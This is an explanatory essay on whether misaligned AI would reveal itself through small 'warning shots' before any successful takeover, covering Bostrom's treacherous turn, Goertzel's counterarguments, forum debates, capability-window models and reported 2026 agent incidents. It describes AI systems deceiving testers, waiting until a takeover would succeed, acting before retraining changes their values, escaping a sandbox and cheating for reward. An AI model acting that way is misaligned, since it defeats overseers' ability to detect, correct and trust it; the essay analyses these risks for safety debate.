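# Would misaligned AI fail visibly before it could succeed? The argument over early warning shots

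## The question and its terms

Developers train modern AI systems, but training does not reliably give a system the aims they intended. Many people who work on AI safety worry that a capable enough system with the wrong aims could permanently take power from humans. They disagree about what would happen before that. Early systems with bad aims may be unreliable and easy to catch, so that people see small failures, become alarmed and fix the problem in time. Or the first serious sign of trouble may be a successful attempt to take power.

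The answer affects what people should do now. A government that expects small failures first can reasonably wait for one before imposing costly rules. If it doesn't expect them, it has to act on arguments about systems nobody has built yet, which is much harder to justify to voters.

Two invented cases show the difference. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, using other software) pay its suppliers. The agent has picked up an aim that nobody gave it, and it needs money to pursue that aim. It invents a supplier and sends a payment to a bank account that matches no contract. An accountant finds the payment at the end of the month, reads the agent's records and calls the developer. The company has lost a few thousand dollars, and both it and the developer now know what the agent was after.

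Now suppose the agent has the same aim but pays every bill correctly for years. Because of this record, thousands of firms trust it with their accounts, then their contracts, then their computer security. It acts on its aim only when nobody can stop it or undo what it does.

A *misaligned AI* is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or especially clever. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan asked why such a system would be so much worse than a really bad employee. His guest Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the comparison was fair and attributed the difference mostly to numbers. He said that if machines come to do nearly all the important mental work, it will be as if there were ten bad employees for every human being.

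A *takeover attempt* is an AI's attempt to gain power that humans could not take back. The patient agent makes one, but the thief doesn't, or at least doesn't get far enough for anyone to tell. The thief's act is a *warning shot*, which is a harmful or alarming act by a misaligned AI that falls short of catastrophe and could change what people believe or do.

The more dramatic warning shots can only come from AIs in the *capability window*, the range of ability in which an AI can do alarming harm but would fail at takeover. The window's upper limit, above which a takeover attempt would succeed, depends on the defenders as well as the AI. An AI that could overwhelm an unprepared world might lose to defenders with good computer security and strong AI systems of their own.

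### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the pessimistic answer its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* begins with a scenario in which a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the AI systems in control. Some people call for regulation, and others for smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. Engineers build the smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and the public concludes from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

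Then researchers test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves well, and better as it gets smarter. By this time large industries and many scientific careers depend on the technology, and the people who predicted disaster have been wrong for years. The researchers let the AI out, and it turns on them. The rule that smarter AI is safer held only while the systems were weak.

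Bostrom calls this reversal the *treacherous turn*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough it strikes, "without warning or provocation", and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. It behaves well in the sandbox because good behavior is the way out, and an AI wants to get out to pursue its aims whether they are friendly or unfriendly. *Treacherous Turn*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, adds two further reasons for a weak agent to be agreeable. It gets more by trading with others than by fighting them, and it cannot resist if its operators decide to shut it down. Neither reason applies once the agent is strong enough.

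The usual picture is of an AI that bides its time, but Bostrom warns against reading the idea so narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival, if it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might then malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and trust the next system more. (On this version even a visible failure could be part of the plan, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to learn from failures.)

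He also describes an AI that has nothing to hide for most of its development. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only in ordinary ways, by giving helpful answers and earning money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It goes ahead if it can already overpower any opposition, and otherwise hides the idea until it can.

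### The stage in the middle

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, broke the treacherous turn into stages in order to compare Bostrom's view with that of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects it. The stages follow the AI's growing intelligence:

1. At a low level, the AI can only do simple tasks that people want done. Its values differ from theirs, but the difference has no effect on what it does.
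2. At an intermediate level, the AI realizes that its values are unwanted, and that humans would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them. It also discovers that it can successfully pretend to have the values they want.
3. At a high level, the AI takes control of the world, so that humans can no longer reprogram it or shut it down, and pursues the values it had all along.

Goertzel objects to the intermediate stage because he thinks an AI of middling intelligence would find the pretense too hard to keep up. He did not name his view, so Baum and colleagues called it the *sordid stumble*, in which an AI that lacks the values humans want reveals this through its behavior before it can deceive them about it.

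A misaligned AI could reveal itself too early in two ways. It might do something people hate because it hasn't yet learned that they hate it, or it might know that its values are unwanted but be unable to hide them. Bostrom's argument requires the AI to overcome both problems before it gives itself away. This is easier for the AI with the happy sponsor, because its behavior stays welcome until quite late, so it has much less time in which it could reveal itself.

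Suppose that an AI with good values passes every test, while an AI with bad values has an independent 50% chance of failing each one. Ten passes then cut the odds that a tested AI has bad values by a factor of about a thousand. But if an AI with bad values can hide them perfectly, no number of passes changes the odds. People who accept Bostrom's intermediate stage and people who reject it can therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same well-behaved system.

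One case suggests that hiding may take less intelligence than Goertzel supposes. In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) recounts how Charles Ofria, a computer scientist studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate, tried to stop them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation he paused the program, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent did. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment's inputs, which were always the same, and to stop replicating when they received them.

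Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

These organisms did not plan or lie. Ofria's test selected for hiding by deleting every fast replicator that failed to hide. So a system can conceal something from its testers without elaborate deception, and that counts against the stumble. But the organisms could beat only the test they had evolved under, and the rising replication rates outside it exposed them. They also lacked the ability to wait for a better moment, which is what makes Bostrom's scenario frightening.

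Ofria caught them because he was watching closely, and Baum and colleagues make a related point about the whole debate. The turn and the stumble describe the AI, but the outcome also depends on how hard humans are trying to notice deception. Depending on that effort, a clumsy deceiver can succeed or a skilled one can fail.

Baum and colleagues also wrote the disagreement into a risk model, in which the probability of catastrophe is a product of six others. They set to 1 the three that play no part in this dispute, which leaves

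P = P₃ × P₄ × P₅.

Here P₃ works as the chance that humans fail to contain the AI, P₄ is the chance that they fail to make its goals safe, and P₅ is the chance that the AI does not make its own goals safe. Someone unsure whether to believe Bostrom or Goertzel can give each a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1, and take the average:

P₃ = W_B × P₃(turn) + W_G × P₃(stumble).

Because the model multiplies these terms, anyone who thinks containment would fail half as often if Goertzel is right should also think the total risk would be half as large. Baum and colleagues give values for the terms only as illustration, so the model can help locate the dispute but not settle it.

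### What counts as a warning shot

People who argue about warning shots often have different events in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, set a high bar in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020). An event counts only if it makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. He later specified that more than half of those who are skeptical or dismissive at the time have to change their minds. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart human politician that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets as far as North Korea before someone stops it.

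Christiano, replying to Kokotajlo, thought this standard was too high. He said that under it, COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for existential risk from pandemics, and there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. His own, more ordinary standard includes AI employees that embezzle funds, AI assistants that threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers that desert. The choice of standard also changes the size of the capability window. Kokotajlo thought the window was very narrow. Christiano found that plausible if a warning shot has to involve seizing a country, but not if killing many people or scaring those who hear about it is enough.

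Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, defined the term differently in the discussion of his post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He called something a warning shot for a given problem if a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm because of that problem. By this definition, a deceptive model that does harm after deployment while actively trying to evade detection is a warning shot for deception, even if it never attempts a takeover, but a model found to deceive researchers in a lab test is not. Hubinger compared the difference to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl to point to.

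Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who argued with both Hubinger and Kokotajlo in that discussion, counted laboratory findings as warning shots. He even included a game-playing AI that learned to collect points instead of finishing a boat race. At Kokotajlo's request, he gave probabilities for warning shots of different sizes.

| Size of the warning shot | One of Shah's examples | Shah's probability |
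|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little added caution | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it appears to grasp it | Already happened |
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing the user would disapprove | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides its plan from all humans | 60% |
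| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

For these estimates, Shah assumed that AI ability grows without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems that could deliberately cause that much damage are doing a significant amount of the world's work. He said the 20% mostly reflected his reluctance to rule that outcome out. These are one person's guesses, but the drop from 90% to 20% is large enough that two people could agree on every row and still give opposite answers to "will there be a warning shot?" because they have different rows in mind.

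In the discussion, Shah accepted that the world might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but he didn't think anyone could infer much about the future from this. Kokotajlo accepted that smaller incidents would probably occur, but doubted that they would make institutions much more careful. By the end, they disagreed more about how people would react to an embezzling AI than about whether there would be one.

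### Three ways to be incompetent

The claim that "the first misaligned systems will be incompetent" is also unclear about which abilities they would lack. In the same exchange, Kokotajlo pointed out that skill at taking over the world, at deception, and at knowing whether one could take over right now are different abilities. An AI could be good at one and bad at the others, and each weakness would look different to observers.

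An AI that is bad at *hiding* reveals its aims, possibly before it has done any damage. The agent that paid a made-up supplier through an account with no contract failed in this way, since it succeeded in stealing the money but left evidence in the records.

An AI can also be bad at *carrying out a plan*. It might steal the money without leaving a trace and then waste it, or seize control of a data center and shut down the machines it is running on. People may learn little from such failures, even when they do a lot of harm, because the result looks like an accident if the AI has hidden its purpose well.

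An AI can also be bad at *judging its own chances*. It might hide and plan well but strike too early because it overrates its position or doesn't know about a safeguard. This weakness is the most likely to produce an open takeover attempt that fails, and only such an attempt would meet the highest bars for a warning shot. An AI that underrates its chances waits longer than it needs to and gives no warning in the meantime. An AI that knows its odds are poor but acts anyway, because it expects its operators to replace it next week, has not misjudged its chances.

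People's answers to the main question depend largely on which of these weaknesses they expect to last. Some think misaligned AI will fail visibly before it can succeed, because deception and long plans are hard and early systems will be bad at both. Others think it might not fail first, because a system that hides well and judges its chances well can wait until it is likely to win. Still others expect visible failures but doubt they will do much good, since developers may patch each one and everyone else may take it for an ordinary bug.

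## The view that misaligned AI will stumble first

Goertzel's case for the sordid stumble starts from the difficulty of lying. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he noted that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". A liar has to keep each false claim consistent with everything people can check and with every other false claim. Ten lies make 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and a hundred lies make 4,950. A system that tells the truth avoids this problem, because true statements cannot contradict one another.

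### Why having values may be easier than faking them

Goertzel makes a similar argument about values. He agrees with Bostrom and others that human values are so complicated that an AI with randomly chosen aims would almost certainly not respect them, but he sees hope in this complexity because it makes the values hard to fake. An AI that fakes them has to work out what a decent person would do in each new situation, which is most of what having the values requires. It must also keep its real aims in mind and notice when it could safely act on them. Goertzel argues that for a system with limited computing power, learning to hold the values is much easier than faking them. He points out that people who live in a foreign culture very often end up adopting it sincerely.

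He calls this the Value Learning Thesis. It holds that an AI will very likely act on human values in earnest once it reaches about human-level intelligence, provided three conditions are met. The AI has to grow to that level from below it. Its teachers have to convey human values consistently and thoroughly, through practical dealings with people and not just as abstract rules. And the AI must generally have little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, a journal article on the same thesis, Goertzel concedes that it is far from proven but considers it more solid than the claims behind Bostrom's fears.

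Another argument for this view, from Baum and colleagues, is that decent values may be easier for a mind to acquire than the ability to take over the world. Almost all people have values that others can live with, but almost none could take over the world. They note that a single bodyguard might have killed even Genghis Khan. They add that AI minds may differ too much from human ones for the comparison to hold.

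The conditions fit current AI less well than the systems Goertzel had in mind. In the IEET essay, he set aside many of Bostrom's worries because they concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He thought pure reinforcement learning was too inefficient ever to teach an AI human values. Developers now train models on human text first, then rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Many models also reason at length before they answer, which gives them room to think about more than the request. Goertzel allowed that the thesis might be truer of some designs than others.

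### Misbehaving before knowing better

If the Value Learning Thesis is right, a well-taught AI gives no warning because it isn't misaligned. The prediction of an early stumble applies to an AI whose teaching went wrong. On Baum and colleagues' account of Goertzel, such an AI misbehaves before it knows what people object to. For example, an accounting agent with an aim of its own might transfer money straight to itself in its first week, because it had not yet learned to hide the theft by inventing a supplier.

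Goertzel's argument is most plausible for an AI that learns about people mainly by dealing with them, as a child does. A language model first learns from an enormous body of human writing, which includes accounts of embezzlement and auditing and quite possibly of the treacherous turn. It can therefore know that people object to theft before it has had a chance to steal anything, which may reverse the order of events that Goertzel's argument requires. His point about skill still holds, though, because knowing that people would object does not make a system good at hiding what it does.

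Richard Loosemore, whose article partly inspired Goertzel's essay, expected early trouble for a different reason. Suppose programmers test an AI on harder and harder requests. It puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet and explains why changing one line would spoil the meter. Then they ask it to maximize human happiness, and it proposes to rewire everyone's brain with a dopamine drip. The AI could reach this plan only by ignoring nearly everything it knows about what the programmers meant. Loosemore argued that a machine with this defect would have shown it long before, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

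Goertzel says he doesn't fully follow the argument but thinks he gets the intuition. The intuition applies well to an AI that misunderstands its orders, but not to one that understands them perfectly and has different goals, since that AI would also stack the blocks.

In his 2015 review *Superintelligence*, which shares its main title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel grants that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to expect one to be especially likely. He objects to arguments about what a random mind would do, because an AI's builders design and teach it. He also suggests that researchers could study AIs of less than human intelligence to see under what conditions they turn on their creators, and whether the relationship between the two makes a difference. Such experiments would be informative, but a count of observed turns would leave out any AI that recognized the experiment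 and behaved well.

Goertzel has another reason for optimism besides expecting misaligned AI to stumble first. In the podcast debate *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, he told Shapira that a superintelligence could well converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty, which would make an early warning less necessary.

### Many systems with many motives

Goertzel's argument is about how well a single AI can pretend, whereas Christiano's 2020 forecast is about many AIs and could hold even if some of them pretended very well. He actually expected the embezzling AI employees and deserting AI soldiers he described in his answer to Kokotajlo. He thought many systems would fail on a large scale in ways that look like malice, and then cover up the failure. These failures would be rare relative to the number of systems, but one would occasionally become a scandal. Most people would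 then see a serious problem, and many would work on it because an AI employee that steals is not very useful.

The forecast depends on misaligned AIs having different goals. If they all wanted to take over the world, the only frightening event anyone saw might be a failed takeover. Christiano put the chance that their goals would be this uniform at perhaps 10 to 20%.

An example with invented numbers shows why differences between systems matter. Suppose companies run 1,000 misaligned systems, and each has a 1% chance of doing something rash this year. If the systems differ enough for those chances to be independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, it is 99%. Real companies do run many copies of a few models, which counts against Christiano's forecast, but copies with different tasks and information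 may not all decide the same way.

Kokotajlo replied that he had never imagined all AIs wanting to take over the world. He had assumed that skeptics would dismiss an embezzling AI as one bad apple. But he conceded that his question had been unfair, because it asked about single events. He wrote that a series of smaller incidents that gradually convinced most skeptics would be just as good, and much more likely. This is a large concession to the stumble view, because it means that no single AI has to do anything spectacular if enough of them misbehave in public.

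### Why companies might weed out unreliable systems

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more commercial version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to change how they work. On their account, a company gives a system important decisions only after the system has done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it, so they never give it a decision that could hurt many people.

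On this view, unreliability protects people because an unreliable system shows its faults and fails to earn trust. But this filter only removes faults that show up in small tasks, and Bostrom's AI gets out of its sandbox by doing well at everything people ask of it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. Their argument therefore depends on developers being good at catching deception, a similar assumption to Goertzel's that AIs will be bad at it.

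The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that trouble would arrive all at once. He thinks "foom", slang for an AI rapidly improving itself until nobody can stop it, would take an unlikely combination of events, including owners who fail to notice. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI causes harm in a way that resembles this scenario, for example by deceiving its owners or fighting them for control. Owners would pay more for each feature of the scenario present in the case. Such a law helps only if lesser harms come before a catastrophe. If they do, companies would have a financial reason to prevent them well before anybody's survival was at stake.

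### Agents that disable themselves

An AI could also fail because it doesn't understand that it is a physical thing. Researchers use the term "embedded agency" for the underlying problem of how an agent can reason about a world that includes itself. In the 2020 discussion, one contributor imagined a dangerously powerful AI that destroys a data center without realizing that its own program runs there. A similar AI might try to take over the world without making backups because it doesn't realize that pulling a plug would stop it.

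The same contributor described an AI whose only goal is to seize control of its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. If its operators put barriers in the way, the AI would grab whatever resources it needed, smash the barriers, get its reward and then do nothing more. This would be terrifying, but humans would still be in charge afterward.

Someone else in the discussion proposed an extremely impatient AI whose only aim is to maximize the chance that its own computer case is damaged within the hour. It doesn't have time to invent advanced technology, so it hacks a nuclear weapon and targets itself. The deadline limits how far its plans can reach, but the strike could still kill people nearby.

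These cases suggest that crude designs may contain accidental safeguards, because an AI that is able to undermine itself will tend to do so. The contributor who made this argument was unwilling to rely on it to protect humanity, and put the chance of this kind of warning shot at 2 to 10%. Kokotajlo objected that the AI might disable itself before it did anything scary, in which case engineers would see a crash and restart the machine.

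The argument has probably also weakened over time. An AI built on a language model can explain what a data center is and what happens when one loses power. It might still fail to apply this knowledge to itself in the middle of a task, but it no longer seems safe to assume that it would know nothing about its place in the world.

### Retraining, uneven skills and slower progress

*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a newer case for visible failure, based on the fact that developers often retrain and replace their models. Bostrom's patient AI has to keep the same aims and the same plan until it is strong enough. A model that expects retraining to change its values before then might attempt something clumsy, such as taking over the laboratory and giving itself more computing power. The post acknowledges in a note that a model confident that it can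 pass its values on to the next one may quietly do that instead.

The post also appeals to jagged capabilities, meaning that the same system can be very good at some tasks and weak at others. A takeover would draw on many skills, and an AI that is brilliant at most of them could still fail at one. It might overrate its abilities in an unfamiliar situation, or misunderstand a constraint that its plan depends on. This picture fits present systems much better than Goertzel's picture of a generally limited AI.

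Slower progress would give such blind spots more time to cause failures. There may be no failure in the capability window if AI ability jumps past it in a week, but if progress stalls and moderately dangerous systems stay in use for five years, many of them will have many chances to do something alarming.

The post concludes only that the probability of high-profile warning shots is "non-trivial, and potentially higher than earlier discussions often implied". In July 2026, AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Two readers then commented that the incident seemed to be just what the post had described. The post defines a warning shot as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", which is much easier to meet than Kokotajlo's original definition. By the post's definition, the prediction that alarming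 failures would come before catastrophe already looks good.

### What the argument needs

The holders of this view start from different places, but their arguments can combine into one. Each premise needs a particular kind of incompetence.

1. AI systems with unwanted aims will be at work, with the power to do noticeable harm, before any of them could take over. They must be bad at *carrying out* a takeover, yet good enough at ordinary work for people to trust them with money or computers.
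2. At least one of them will act on its aims during this time. It must be bad at *judging its chances*, or unaware that people would object, or have some reason not to wait.
3. What it does will fall short of catastrophe. It must either want something modest or be bad at *carrying out* its plan.
4. It will leave evidence of what it was after. It must be bad at *hiding*.
5. People will find that evidence, and understand it, before a more capable system succeeds. No weakness in the AI guarantees this.

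Christiano's argument about the many motives of AIs is the best reason to expect some AI to act early, and frequent retraining is a further reason. The example of the self-disabling agent and the unevenness of AI capabilities help explain why the attempt would fall short. Goertzel's point about a web of lies mainly concerns the evidence an AI would leave behind.

Jagged capabilities make an AI more likely to have one of these weaknesses without the others. But with thousands of different systems in use, a combination that reveals misalignment only has to occur once, so the first four premises are fairly plausible together.

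The last one is harder. According to Baum and colleagues, Goertzel expects humans to see through the AI's lies because they are smarter than it and control it. But the clumsy deceiver that Baum and colleagues warned of still succeeds if nobody looks hard. Suppose the accounting agent steals twenty times and leaves clear evidence each time. If reviewers read 1% of its records and recognize half of the thefts they read about, they have about a 10% chance of catching any. If they read 20% of the same agent's records, the chance is 88%.

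Being smarter than the AI also helps less than it seems to. A reviewer who is smarter overall may still be slower than the agent at reading code or following thousands of payments, and may have too many agents to watch. Companies have a good reason to look for thefts from their own accounts, but much less reason to look for misbehavior that doesn't cost them money, such as an agent quietly giving itself access to more computers while it keeps doing excellent work.

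## The view that a capable AI need not fail first

When Kokotajlo asked for plausible warning shots in 2020, he doubted that an AI able to do serious harm would be careless enough to misbehave repeatedly and leave evidence each time. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one too strong to fail at takeover, and that an AI in this range would probably realize it was there and wait.

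These are two separate arguments. The first is that if AIs cross the capability window in a few weeks, people may see no failures even if every AI in it is reckless. The second is that if misaligned AIs wait until they can win, people may see no failures even if AIs spend ten years in the window.

| | Misaligned AIs act as soon as they can | Misaligned AIs wait |
|---|---|---|
| Wide window | Many visible failures | Years of good behavior, then a takeover attempt that probably succeeds |
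| Narrow window | Few failures or none, for lack of time | No failures before the takeover attempt |

The stumble view is right only in the top left cell. Someone who gives each argument a 50% chance of being right, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of many visible failures at only 25%. In reality, each argument can be partly right, and the two aren't quite independent, because an AI in a narrow window doesn't have to keep up its pretense for as long.

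### How much ability lies between frightening and unstoppable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the starkest version of the view. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title question with "maybe" but adds that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". By superintelligence they mean an AI that outthinks humans at everything. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone does not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second, so any clear disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

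Part of this view is true by definition, since an AI that tries to take over and fails was not above the window's upper limit. The more interesting part concerns weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon. A moon landing takes many abilities at once, and a species that lacks a few of them stays on the ground. If takeover is like that, AIs could look fairly harmless until shortly before one succeeds.

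The game of Go offers some evidence that the window is narrow. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. It also says that in board games and protein structure prediction, AIs spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before far surpassing it. If the window is about as wide as the gap between a competent criminal and a brilliant one, AIs might cross it just as quickly.

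But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, under rules that never change. An AI trying to take over would have to deal with armies, factories and suspicious people, and it could not practice on them in private. Go programs had also beaten amateurs for years before one beat a professional. So even in Go, the width of the window depends on whether we measure it from the level of a decent amateur or a weak professional.

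Christiano asked Kokotajlo whether his claim about the narrow range was true of humans. One person with a bomb has long been able to kill many people and terrify a country without being able to take it over. By this comparison the range is very wide, unless a warning shot has to involve something like seizing North Korea.

The comparison works less well for how long AIs would stay in the window than for how wide the window is. A bomber who waits five years is no closer to ruling the country, so he gains little by waiting. He stays in the window all his life, as nearly everyone does, and societies have had centuries to learn how to deal with people like him. But AI developers are trying to make their systems more capable as fast as they can, so even if Christiano is right about the width, AIs might not spend long in the window.

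### Dividing the width by the speed

Let W be the width of the window on some scale of ability, and v the speed of progress in points per year. The time that the most capable AIs spend in the window is then

T = W / v.

If developers release a new model every g years, the number of model generations in the window is

N = T / g = W / (v × g),

where v × g is the gain from one generation to the next.

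The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are based on a window 12 points wide and a new model every six months.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 points a year | 48 points a year |
| Time in the window | 2 years | 3 months |
| Gain per generation | 3 points | 24 points |
| Generations in the window | 4 | 0.5 |

If the window between a model strong enough to alarm people and one too strong to stop is half a generation wide, each new model advances by twice the width of the window, so there is an even chance that no released model lands in it. In that case, people would see a model too weak to alarm them, followed by one too strong to stop. This could happen even if ability rose smoothly in the lab, because a half-trained model passes through the window before anyone gives it work to do.

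Suppose that Christiano is right and the window is three times as wide, at 36 points. With fast progress, AIs would still cross it in nine months. Suppose also that the first alarming failure comes as soon as they enter it, and that people need eighteen months to investigate, agree on what happened and pass a law. People would have six months to spare with slow progress and the narrow window, but would be nine months short with fast progress and the wide one. A wider window gives people proportionally more time, but a large enough increase in speed can more than cancel this.

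More frequent releases wouldn't solve the problem. If developers released a model every month in the fast case, three generations would fall within the narrow window instead of half of one. People would have more chances to see a failure, but still only three months to respond.

The example also assumes a constant speed, which may be too generous. Christiano told an audience in November 2026 that AI systems that design and train their successors "could cause rapid acceleration", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He argued that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and that limits on computing power would hold it back more.

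Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, the other researcher in the discussion, puts the chance at around 20%. Even Erdil's figure is high enough to matter to anyone counting on a long warning.

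Acceleration of this kind would probably come late in the window, because an AI that can do most of the work of AI research is also likely to have many of the skills needed for a takeover. AIs might therefore spend years near the bottom of the window, where failures are easy to dismiss, and only weeks near the top. Christiano also worries about whether anyone would notice trouble during those weeks. He says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to recognize when things start to go badly wrong (quoted by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

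### Patience in a wide window

Kokotajlo's best example of patience is a mutiny. A ship's captain suspects that his crew might turn on him. The crew's anger and the number of plotters grow a little every week, so for a long time a mutiny would do real damage but fail. Sensible plotters do nothing during that time, so the captain sees an obedient crew until they take the ship.

He offered the example in reply to Shah, who thought a sudden jump in AI ability would be the likely reason if no warning shots came. The mutiny example doesn't require such a jump, only that abilities arrive in a certain order. Suppose AIs get steadily better at deceiving people, judging their own chances and taking over, but become good at the first two earlier. Then the first AI to attempt a takeover will probably succeed, because earlier AIs could hide their goals and predict that an attempt would fail.

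Shah accepted this for takeover attempts but not for smaller deceptions. He said the same reasoning would imply that no human deceives another until he can take over the world, yet humans cheat one another all the time. Kokotajlo answered that smaller deceptions usually get punished. If an AI tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money, the executive will try to recover it and will at least shut the AI down. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that can achieve its goal before it is shut down, or one that uses the money to build a copy of itself in North Korea, where the executive can't reach it.

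This exchange shows that the argument from patience works best for an AI with a large and distant aim, which loses everything if its operators shut it down early. The argument is weak for an AI that wants a high score on today's task, because that AI has nothing to wait for. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes current training methods as producing the second kind, models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Such models should fail often and visibly, but their failures wouldn't rule out a patient model among them, because a patient model would look like one of the honest ones.

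Kokotajlo also thought that an AI with little to gain by waiting might attempt a takeover even with a 1% chance of success. He put the probability of something like this happening at about 5%.

Hubinger's expectation is more specific than Kokotajlo's. He wrote that in the case of deception he expects no warning shot at all by default, because a model whose aim is takeover can hold back until an attempt would work. (He now leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.)

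He also argued that if a model is deceptive but too clumsy to hide it, its developers should find out during training and not release it. The deceptive models that reach the public will then mostly be the ones that hide well. Shah, who counted laboratory findings as warning shots, didn't see this as an argument against warnings.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and they did the company real harm. Hubinger assumes that developers can safely catch clumsy models before release. Testing is less safe when the models are good at hacking, and some of the failures he expected to stay in the laboratory may happen in public.

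Another objection to the case for patience is retraining, which *Preparing for a Warning Shot* presents as a reason for an AI to act before its values change. In 2020, Hubinger said he expected developers to build each model in much the same way as the last, so a deceptive model's replacement would probably also be deceptive and have similar goals. A model that expects such a successor has less reason to act early, because it loses little by being replaced. Shah asked why misaligned goals would match from one model to the next, even if the training methods did. This is a fair question, because developers would not be trying to reproduce a goal they never intended.

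A wide window makes it less likely that every misaligned AI holds back, because it contains more generations. If each generation in the slow example independently had an 80% chance of holding back, all four would do so only about 41% of the time. With a single generation in the window, the chance would be 80%. Someone who expects fast progress therefore has less need to assume that misaligned AIs are very disciplined.

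### Where the limits of the window are now

The incidents of 2026 show that AIs have passed the lower limit of the window, at least by any ordinary standard of what is alarming. Soares told the writer of *Loss of control*, an August 2026 column in DT Next, that the Hugging Face attack was possibly a "big moment" for the world, and called it "GPT's first felony". The attack is consistent with his book, since the agents were far from superintelligent. But it is evidence against the no-warning view if that view is taken to mean that nothing alarming would happen first.

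The upper limit of AI capability is unknown. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. In the same article, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that on the current trajectory there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

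If that happened by November 2027, AIs would have become able to overthrow a government about sixteen months after the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano's present alarm is consistent with his old view that the window is wide, because AIs could cross even a wide window that quickly if progress is fast enough.

The attack gives little information about the upper limit. In Christiano and Wiblin's account, it followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Both concern the agents' aims, not their skill, and since they didn't try to take over, nobody learned how far they would have got. A failed attempt would at least show that the limit lay above that AI's ability, but until then people have to estimate it from tests and expert opinion.

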